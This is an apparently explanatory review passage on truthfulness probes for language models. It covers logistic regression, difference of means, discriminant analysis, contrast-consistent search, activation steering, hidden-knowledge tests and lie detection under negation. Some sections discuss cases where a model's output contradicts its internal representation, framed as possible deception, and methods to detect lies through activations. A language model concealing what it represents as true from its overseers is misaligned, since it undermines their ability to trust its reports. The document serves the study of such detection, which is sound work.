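Reading the activation at a statement's full stop only works if the model carries the information forward to that token. LLaMA-2-70B did so for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) criticises reading only the last token for this reason, and trains its probe on every token of a statement. For a program, a researcher can add a question after the code and read the activation at the last token of that prompt, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) does.

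### Four ways to fit a probe

The remaining step is to turn each stored activation *x* into a score. In the formulas below, a dot between two lists of numbers means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products, and σ(*z*) is again 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

**Logistic regression** is the linear probe described earlier, with weights *w* and a constant *b*:

p(true) = σ(w·x + b)

Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights because there are thousands of weights and often only a few thousand examples. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a strong penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952.

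**Difference of means** needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements and those of the false ones, and subtracts one average from the other:

δ = μ(true) − μ(false)

score = δ·(x − m)

Here *m* is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means "true".

**Linear discriminant analysis** also corrects for noise:

score = δ·Σ⁻¹(x − m)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies among statements with the same label and how much the numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each one by its variance.

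Suppose an activation has only two numbers, with variances of 1 and 4 and zero covariance. The average activations for true and false statements differ by (1, 1), and a new statement's activation lies at (1, −2) from their midpoint.

- Difference of means gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1, so the statement counts as false.
- Discriminant analysis gives 1 × 1/1 + 1 × (−2)/4 = +0.5, so it counts as true.

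The second number points strongly to "false", but it is noisy, so discriminant analysis gives it a quarter of the weight. If both groups are normally distributed and equally common, a score of +0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance that the statement is true. Discriminant analysis would be right on 71% of statements, and difference of means on 67%.

Marks and Tegmark prove that, under the same assumptions about the data and with unlimited examples, logistic regression finds the same direction as discriminant analysis. The correction is hard to estimate with real activations because a list of 4,000 numbers has about 8 million variances and covariances, far more than the number of examples. Lee and colleagues therefore used a version of discriminant analysis that pulls the estimates towards a simpler pattern. It reached 0.920, compared with 0.834 for difference of means and 0.952 for logistic regression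 with the penalty.

**A small neural network** can learn patterns that no weighted sum can express. Azaria and Mitchell's has three hidden layers, with 256, 128 and 64 units:

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)

h₃ = ReLU(W₃h₂ + b₃)

p(true) = σ(w·h₃ + b)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. For activations of 4,096 numbers, this network has about 1.1 million adjustable numbers, while a linear probe has 4,097.

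A network this large might memorise its training sentences. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, which gave the accuracies above. As a further check, they trained it on randomly shuffled labels, and it fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. They conclude that the network lacks the capacity to memorise everything. But they trained it for only five passes through the data, and it could probably memorise far more with longer training, so the result on the unseen topic is better evidence against memorisation.

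A neural network may be little better than logistic regression at predicting truthfulness from hidden activations. When Lee and colleagues trained both on the same layer with carefully chosen settings, the two AUROCs differed by at most 0.002.

### Contrast-consistent search

All four methods need someone to know which statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and is meant to still work if models begin answering questions that people cannot check. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

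The method starts with yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and completes each one twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No". The language model processes both versions. The researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", because otherwise the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the final word. They then train a linear probe to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all questions:

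consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

Here p(yes) is the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p(no) is the same for the "No" version. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. The loss needs both terms because a probe could make the consistency term zero by outputting 0.5 for everything, which makes the confidence term 0.25, or make the confidence term zero by outputting 0 for everything, which makes the consistency term 1. Both terms are near zero only when one version scores close to 1 and the other close to 0. The final answer is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which is 0.85 in this example.

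The loss stays the same if the two probabilities swap places, so CCS can separate the statements into two groups without indicating which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so even a useless probe would score at least 50%. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels.

On ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers.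 This makes the result weaker evidence that a model's activations still encode the truth when its output is false.

A more basic objection is that truth isn't the only property that belongs to exactly one version of each pair. If every question came with a stranger's opinion about the answer, only one version would agree with the stranger, and a probe that detected this agreement could reach a loss of zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) uses this kind of argument to dispute that the loss picks out knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the hidden assumption that truth is the most prominent difference between the versions once the effect of the final word is removed. CCS works if this assumption holds, but it isn't guaranteed to.

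The research group EleutherAI found that the results of contrast-consistent search (CCS) varied a lot between runs, datasets and models. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, CCS had an average AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A supervised probe is the better choice for anyone with a few hundred reliable labels.

### Changing the model's answer

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe detects by editing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models prompts such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'. This statement is:" and compared the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the activations for an average false statement would give that statement the probe score of an average true one.

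The table shows the effect of the edits made with probes trained on statements about cities and their negations. A value of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means the model confidently treated false statements as true, or true statements as false.

| Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
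| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

Difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, including those with probes trained on other true and false statements. But all three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

The two-number example shows how a direction can work well for classifying but poorly for editing. An edit has to add (1, 1) to turn an average false statement into an average true one. Discriminant analysis uses the direction (1, 0.25) because it treats the second number as less reliable. Scaled in the same way, its edit would add about (1.18, 0.29), which leaves the second number closer to its average for false statements than to its average for true ones.

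Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, found the same ordering in free-form answers. They shifted activations inside LLaMA-7B while it answered questions about common misconceptions, then scored the answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative. The score was 30.5% with no shift, 31.2% with shifts along a random direction, 33.4% along the CCS direction, 34.8% along the logistic regression direction and 42.3% along the difference of means.

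These experiments show that the directions affect the output, but they are weaker evidence that the directions represent truth. Marks and Tegmark also edited activations along the difference between probable and improbable text. In the 13B model, this had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, larger than those of several truth probes. The Spanish statements had no negations, so their truth and probability were highly correlated (0.95).

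### Is there a single truth direction?

Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for true and false statements along the two directions in which the activations varied most. The true and false statements formed visibly separate groups, even though these directions were chosen without labels. The direction from false to true sometimes differed between datasets. In LLaMA-2-13B, it was opposite for statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, it was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models develop a more general representation of truth, while smaller ones represent narrower properties that only sometimes match truth.

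Lee and colleagues make the strongest case for a single direction. They used ready-made correct and false answers from three datasets and concluded that almost all of the signal is the difference between the average activations for correct answers and for false ones. When they removed that difference from the activations, the AUROC dropped from 0.928 to 0.499, which is about chance.

That drop is weak evidence because it would have happened with almost any data. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that when two groups have the same average, the best linear predictor gives every input the same score. Removing the difference between the averages will therefore make a linear probe fail, however many dimensions the signal has. The better evidence is that a neural network, which could use other patterns, did no better than logistic regression.

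Li, Patel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar test. They trained a second probe at right angles to the first. Because it still beat chance, they inferred that truth occupies several dimensions. But a second probe can beat chance even when truth occupies only one. In the two-number example, truth is a single shift of (1, 1). If the first probe uses the direction (1, 0.25), the true and false averages still differ along the direction at right angles to it, and a second probe there would be right 57% of the time.

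Other results from Lee and colleagues are better evidence for several dimensions. The directions from their three datasets were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction. The direction from ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers that a model had written itself, where 0.5 is chance. Each dataset may therefore have its own dominant direction, so a probe trained on one dataset may not work on new material. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that, in several models, many different positive combinations of a set of directions could steer judgements of true and false.

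### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

A probe with two labels must classify every statement as true or false, even statements about things the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" can be shown to be false with a map, but the model may have learned nothing about Bissau. In that case, the label "false" is factually correct but misrepresents what the model knows.

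Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad studied such cases using statements about invented places, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested probes on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. The researchers also trained separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither", and combined their scores. This combination worked better on both the original topics and new ones.

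The "true" and "false" detectors pointed in nearly independent directions. On a measure that is 1 when two directions lie on the same line and 2 when they are fully independent, they averaged 1.93. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line, the detectors would point in exactly opposite directions and score 1. Part of this independence may arise because both detectors also had to reject the invented statements, and so learned to recognise familiar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are only a stand-in for missing knowledge. They suggest that future work use real facts from after a model's training, which would be a fairer test.

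Their editing experiment also disagrees with the earlier ones, since difference of means had the weakest effect of the four methods they compared. They edited the activation just before the answer word and measured whether the correct word gained more probability than a random one. Marks and Tegmark edited the activations for a finished statement and measured the model's verdict on it. A direction could easily affect how the model judges a sentence but have little effect on how it completes one.

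### What does a working probe prove?

Tran cautions that a probe might succeed because of its own training and not because of anything the language model has learned. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove that a linear probe can recover any property that depends smoothly enough on the input from a large enough set of random features. In a simulation, they passed two hidden numbers through an untrained network, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

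Kutluozen and colleagues propose also predicting the activations from the property, to measure how much of the variation in the activations it explains. In the untrained network, the two hidden numbers explained only about 20%. In a network trained to represent them, with a penalty on large weights, they explained 99%. The other two tests check whether the property aligns with the directions in which the activations vary most, and whether the probe still works under changed conditions. The researchers also tested six trained vision models, which fell between the two networks, but no language models.

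Their theorem casts less doubt on probes for factual truth. The truth of "Oranjestad is in Aruba" is not a smooth function of the letters in the sentence, and an untrained network contains no information about it. With random features, a probe could fit its training sentences but would fail on new facts. Azaria and Mitchell's probe reached 83% on unseen topics, while the same classifier reached only 54% with activations from BERT, an older language model, so the facts must have come from the larger model's training.

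The backward test would probably give a low result for truth in language models. Lee and colleagues found that the shift between true and false answers accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the activations. Activations also have to represent topic, grammar and much else, so this small share is no problem for a classifier, but it does count against describing truth as one of the main axes along which a model organises text.

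It is also unclear whether the probes detect truth or common belief. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their results can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". A probe that detects common belief would pass their tests but classify popular misconceptions as true.

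## Do the activations hold more than the model's own answer shows?

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example in which a language model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" may put most of its probability on "yes" while a linear probe on its activations favours "no". The paper notes that earlier researchers had compared such cases to deception, where the model holds the right answer internally but outputs a different one. If so, reading the activations would reveal knowledge that asking the model doesn't, but a probe and an answer can also disagree for more ordinary reasons.

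### Where probes and answers disagree

Liu and colleagues tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on questions with two possible answers. They counted whichever option the model gave the higher probability as its answer, and trained a linear probe on labelled answers from the same dataset. They also tried a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

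| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe always outperformed the model's answer, but averaging the two worked better still, so the output contained information that the linear probe missed. Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by confidence. In some, the output was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure, so the probe's advantage was mostly better calibration. In others, the output and the probe were reliable on different questions. They called a disagreement "deception" only when the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and they did not claim that the model had any intent. Such cases were rare except in the CREAK dataset,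 where the probe also made many errors.

The model may have scored 50.4% on CREAK by giving nearly all the claims the same answer, which is possible if about half of them are true. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each experiment and thought a better one would probably change the pattern of disagreements, especially on CREAK.

### Ranking the possible answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer the most careful definition of hidden knowledge. For a single question, they pair every correct candidate answer with every incorrect one and count how often the correct one scores higher:

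K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations gives a clearly higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities.

The paper's example question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how three scores ranked six candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
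|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, but its probabilities are inaccurate, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject all six answers.

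Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe had a higher average K than any output score for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best of the output scores.

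For 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave it a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. In practice, the probe can't select a correct answer that the model never produces. Picking the most likely word at each step gave an average accuracy of 21.2% across models, and using the probe to choose among sampled answers raised it to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

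K compares answers to the same question, so neither question difficulty nor a badly placed threshold can produce the gap. That makes this the best evidence for hidden knowledge. The size of the gap is less certain. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but Gekhman and colleagues compared it with only three. They also trained the probe on labelled answers about the same four kinds of fact, but did not train the output scores this way. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that worked examples improved P(True), so a stronger version of P(True) might close part of the gap.

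Newer models also fail to produce facts they have learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models and estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts in their benchmark. Many of the remaining errors came from a failure to recall a fact. Letting the model think before answering recovered a substantial share of these facts, and this requires no access to activations.

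### A threshold in the wrong place

A model can also seem ignorant because it answers YES too readily. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked language models to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical premises. Each of the 600 sets of premises appeared once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single edit. Most edits added or removed a negation, and others swapped two names. For example, a swap could change "the application builds and the module passes its tests" to "the module builds and the application passes its tests".

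When asked whether conclusions were valid, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, regardless of the order of the options, so it was right half the time. But the margin between its YES and NO logits was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. A linear probe on the 18th layer reached an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers trained it on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure.

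The model's answers were useless because it always answered YES. Every margin was above zero, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold of about 2.93 and again tested it on structures they had not used for fitting. An answer then counts as YES only if YES gets more than 95% of the two words' combined probability. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

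Worked examples had almost the same effect. With four examples in the prompt, the average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and accuracy rose to about 82%, while the AUROC only rose from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could achieve that, so the reasoning probably added information. The version of the model that wasn't trained to please people also answered YES almost every time, so that training did not cause the bias.

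Larger models did not have the same problem with the threshold.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the higher logit | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUROC, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

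The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Choosing whichever of YES and NO has the higher logit solves this problem, and a fitted threshold adds nothing. The probe's lead at 8B is only 0.008, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is almost zero.

### Three reasons for an uninformative answer

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to work out why a model's answers carry no information.

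| Case | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Moving the threshold or adding worked examples |
| Signal the output does not use | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the activations |
| No signal | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither |

Only the middle case is hidden knowledge in the strong sense. "No signal" here means that a linear probe can't find one, so a more complex classifier still might.

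A misplaced threshold mostly explains the 0.6B model's logic answers. To look for cases it doesn't explain, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone gave no clue. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which the researchers count as no signal. With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing was missing from the margin. These short paths are an exception to Villuri and colleagues' conclusion that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the logits.

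A threshold also can't fix a reversed answer. The researchers tried 120 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order. In the 90 with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). In the other 30, the model had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a valid conclusion. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round.

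The probe's 0.964 on the logic questions also overstates how much logic it detected. A probe that read the activations for a conclusion without its premises still reached 0.817, because a negated sentence often looks implausible by itself. A better test uses invalid conclusions that swap two roles but keep the same words. On these, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

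Villuri and colleagues got a very different result when they asked models to write the conclusion themselves. Two strong language models judged which conclusions were correct. For the 4B model, a classifier trained on ten surface features of the text, such as length, format and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict labels, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the activations. Under lenient labels, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. The models being tested often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which is easy to see without knowing any logic.

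This was hidden when the researchers used cruder labels, marking a conclusion correct if it shared keywords with the reference. With those labels, the probe (0.856) nearly matched the surface features (0.870). Keyword overlap depends on the surface of the text, so a probe that detects surface features will seem to detect correctness.

The study tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on synthetic tasks in English. The researchers did not test whether changing the activations would move the threshold. The small lead at 8 billion parameters may not hold on ordinary questions or in the much larger models that most people use.

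### Good confidence, poor choices

On factual questions, a probe can be far better calibrated than the confidence a model states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model reasoned, gave an answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 100. The researchers trained a linear probe on the activation just before the answer, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and tested it on other TriviaQA questions and three further datasets. The probe's expected calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence.

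They then sampled 32 answers to each question and let the probe pick one. For comparison, they took the most common answer, and they also counted how many questions had a correct answer anywhere among the 32. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Dataset | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | Accuracy, probe's pick | Accuracy, most common answer | Questions with any correct answer |
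|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.015 | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| NQ-open | 0.436 | 0.078 | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA | 0.661 | 0.075 | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

Part of the probe's advantage in calibration comes from its training labels. When Xi and colleagues used the same 10,000 questions to rescale stated confidence, its calibration error on TriviaQA fell to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. On the other three datasets, the rescaled confidence had an average error of 0.274, compared with about 0.056 for the probe. The probe's main advantage is that its calibration carries over to other factual questions. It did not carry over to competition maths, where the probe still ranked answers well but had an error of 0.398.

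The probe was much worse at choosing between answers to the same question. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.948 over all answers but 0.743 when Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question. Across the four datasets, its same-question AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.650, compared with 0.637 for counting how often each answer came up.

The two probes were trained for different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with those of Gekhman and colleagues. Gekhman and colleagues read the activations after a complete candidate answer and trained mainly on a right and a wrong answer to each question. Xi and colleagues read the activation before the answer and trained on answers to many questions together, which favours a probe that detects which questions the model can answer. In both studies, using the probe to choose an answer brought little or no gain over taking the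 most common answer.

Xi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to output the probe's scores as its confidence. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced the average calibration error on the other three datasets from 0.542 to 0.113. Giving every attempt at a question the same average score reduced the error to 0.099, which makes sense if the probe mostly measures whether the model can answer the question. A model can therefore learn to output much of what the probe detects.

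Neither the probe nor the fine-tuned model detected consistent errors. On some multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer whatever order the options were in, and the probe gave these answers an average score of 0.67.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how far question difficulty alone can raise an AUROC. Their example has two questions with ten answers each. Nine answers to the easy question are correct, and all ten score 1. One answer to the hard question is correct, and all ten score 0. The AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.9, although the score can't distinguish between answers to the same question.

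Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs are of this kind, so λ is 0.18. The AUROC is 0.5 within questions and about 0.988 between them, which gives 0.9 overall. Many studies collect only one answer per question, so λ is 0 and the overall AUROC includes no comparison between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

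Bulut tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a model's answer is correct. For each of 192,315 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the prediction used only whether the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. These predictions reached an AUROC of 0.873.

Bulut also rebuilt David's four-token probe of maths reasoning on a different model. The new version reached an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, close to David's 0.84. Bulut then tested it on 256 attempts at each of 22 problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. When comparing attempts at the same problem, the probe scored 0.496, no better than chance. A second probe, trained on differences between attempts at the same problem, was also at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 after 32. A clear signal appeared in only three problems, and in two of those the failed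 attempts were much shorter, as if the model had skipped the reasoning.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* provides some evidence that a probe can detect more than difficulty. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same layers four times. On logic questions, a probe applied to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. The test used only attempts that had not yet stated an answer in those 48 tokens.

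A second set of questions tested whether difficulty explained this. Token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as its length and the number of proof steps, did about as well as the probe (0.681 versus 0.683). But across 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, which difficulty can't explain.

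The visible text contained much the same information. A classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of those pairs correctly. In a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, and 52% of the time otherwise, so it may have detected attempts that would reach an answer quickly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is too close to chance to show an effect.

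Predicting difficulty is still useful, because a system can use more computation on questions the model is likely to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this with five reasoning models. They measured how concentrated the next-token probabilities were early in each answer to decide how many answers to sample, then used the same measure near the end of each answer to weight its vote. Their method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a plain vote among 256 answers, and generated about 82% fewer tokens.

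### What a claim of hidden knowledge has to beat

The simplest alternative to a probe is a detector that uses only the visible text. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that false responses tended to be longer, and that length alone often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods did. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) got near-perfect scores on widely used benchmarks by measuring text similarity, because the way the benchmarks were built revealed the labels. When they controlled for these flaws, most of the 22 detection methods they tested performed close to chance. Only two trained probes, including Azaria and Mitchell's, consistently did better, so the flaws do not explain everything that probes detect.

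A fair test must also compare the probe with a strong alternative. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, decided in advance that a probe must beat the best method without activations by 0.05 in AUROC. On hard maths problems, their probe reached 0.81 for both a 4B and an 8B model. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was smaller than the required 0.05, but adding its score to the text features improved the predictions.

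Output probabilities can be just as hard for a probe to beat. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared a probe with a fitted measure of the model's uncertainty as predictors of whether the model was prone to shortcuts on physics problems. The probe scored 0.033 higher, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141. The probe beat word frequencies by 0.11, so comparing it only with them would have made the activations look much more informative.

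The last comparison is between the probe and the model itself after training on the same kind of labels. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL to answer their questions. The probe on the original model was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the fine-tuned model on BoolQ, but 6.9 points less accurate on SciQ and 4.0 points less accurate on CREAK. This shows that a probe's lead over the original model's answers can come from the probe's training on labels. It doesn't prove that the original output already contained the answers, because fine-tuning may put new information into a model.

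A convincing test would therefore compare the probe with each of these on the same examples:

- a classifier that sees only the text, including its length and format;
- a predictor that sees only the question, or a comparison between answers to the same question;
- the logit margin or P(True), with a fitted threshold where the test measures accuracy, and with worked examples in the prompt;
- the same model, fine-tuned on the probe's labels.

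## Do truthfulness probes work on new material and on deliberate lies?

Most of the probes described so far did well on statements that resembled their training data. To be useful for checking a model's answers, a probe must also work on new topics, new wordings and text the model wrote itself. Catching lies is harder still, because a lie depends on what the model represents as true, not only on what is true.

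### The negation objection

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that an early probe failed on negated sentences. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and confirmed that it worked on affirmative sentences about topics it wasn't trained on. They then negated some of the test sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. About half of the negated sentences were true. The table shows the accuracy of probes on layer 52.

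| Test sentences | Science | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, on a topic absent from training | 81.0% | 74.2% |
| Negated, on a topic absent from training | 37.3% | 43.1% |
| Negated, after training on affirmative sentences about all topics and negated ones about the other topic | 60.1% | 59.6% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so the signal had partly reversed rather than disappeared. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that their probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

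*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers a more hopeful explanation. It found that a model's activations represent truth along two dimensions. True and false statements differ in the same way along the first dimension whether or not they contain a negation, but negation reverses the difference along the second.

Suppose the average true affirmative statement lies at (1, 2) from the midpoint, and the average false one at (−1, −2). For negated statements the second number changes sign, so true ones lie at (1, −2) on average. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements uses the direction (1, 2). A true negated statement then scores 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, which counts as false. If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the second number averages out, the direction becomes (1, 0), and the same statement scores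 +1. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* told simple true and false statements apart with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

This may also be why adding negated sentences helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. For the science test, they added 550 negated sentences about companies to about 16,000 other sentences, almost all of them affirmative. The probe could therefore learn to ignore the second number from only about 3% of its training data.

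On the same model, Levinstein and Herrmann got accuracies of only 50% to 57% with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which can't score below 50%. CCS is built around negation, so it should have handled negated sentences better. Its loss was still low, but the probe had learned to detect the word "not". On the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each group were true. This happened even though each group's average activation had been subtracted to prevent it.

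### What would a probe of beliefs have to track?

Levinstein and Herrmann did not expect more varied sentences to solve the problem completely. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, which rules out, for example, claims about how a $15 minimum wage would affect unemployment. The remaining true statements are mostly also the ones that textbooks assert and that anyone can confirm online, so these two properties are as hard to separate from truth as common belief is. A probe for any of the three would be unreliable on disputed questions, where people most want help.

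Imperfect labels make this worse, because where labels follow common belief instead of fact, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth. For example, one sentence in the science dataset lists the five human senses, which isn't clearly true.

A second argument is that even a probe that is always right may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them, and he buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe could be accurate in the same way, because training corrects the probe's errors without changing the model.

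They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents truth. The pattern has to carry information about truth, the model has to use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. The third condition allows for false beliefs. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfect probe of its beliefs would label that statement true, and ordinary probe training would count that label as an error.

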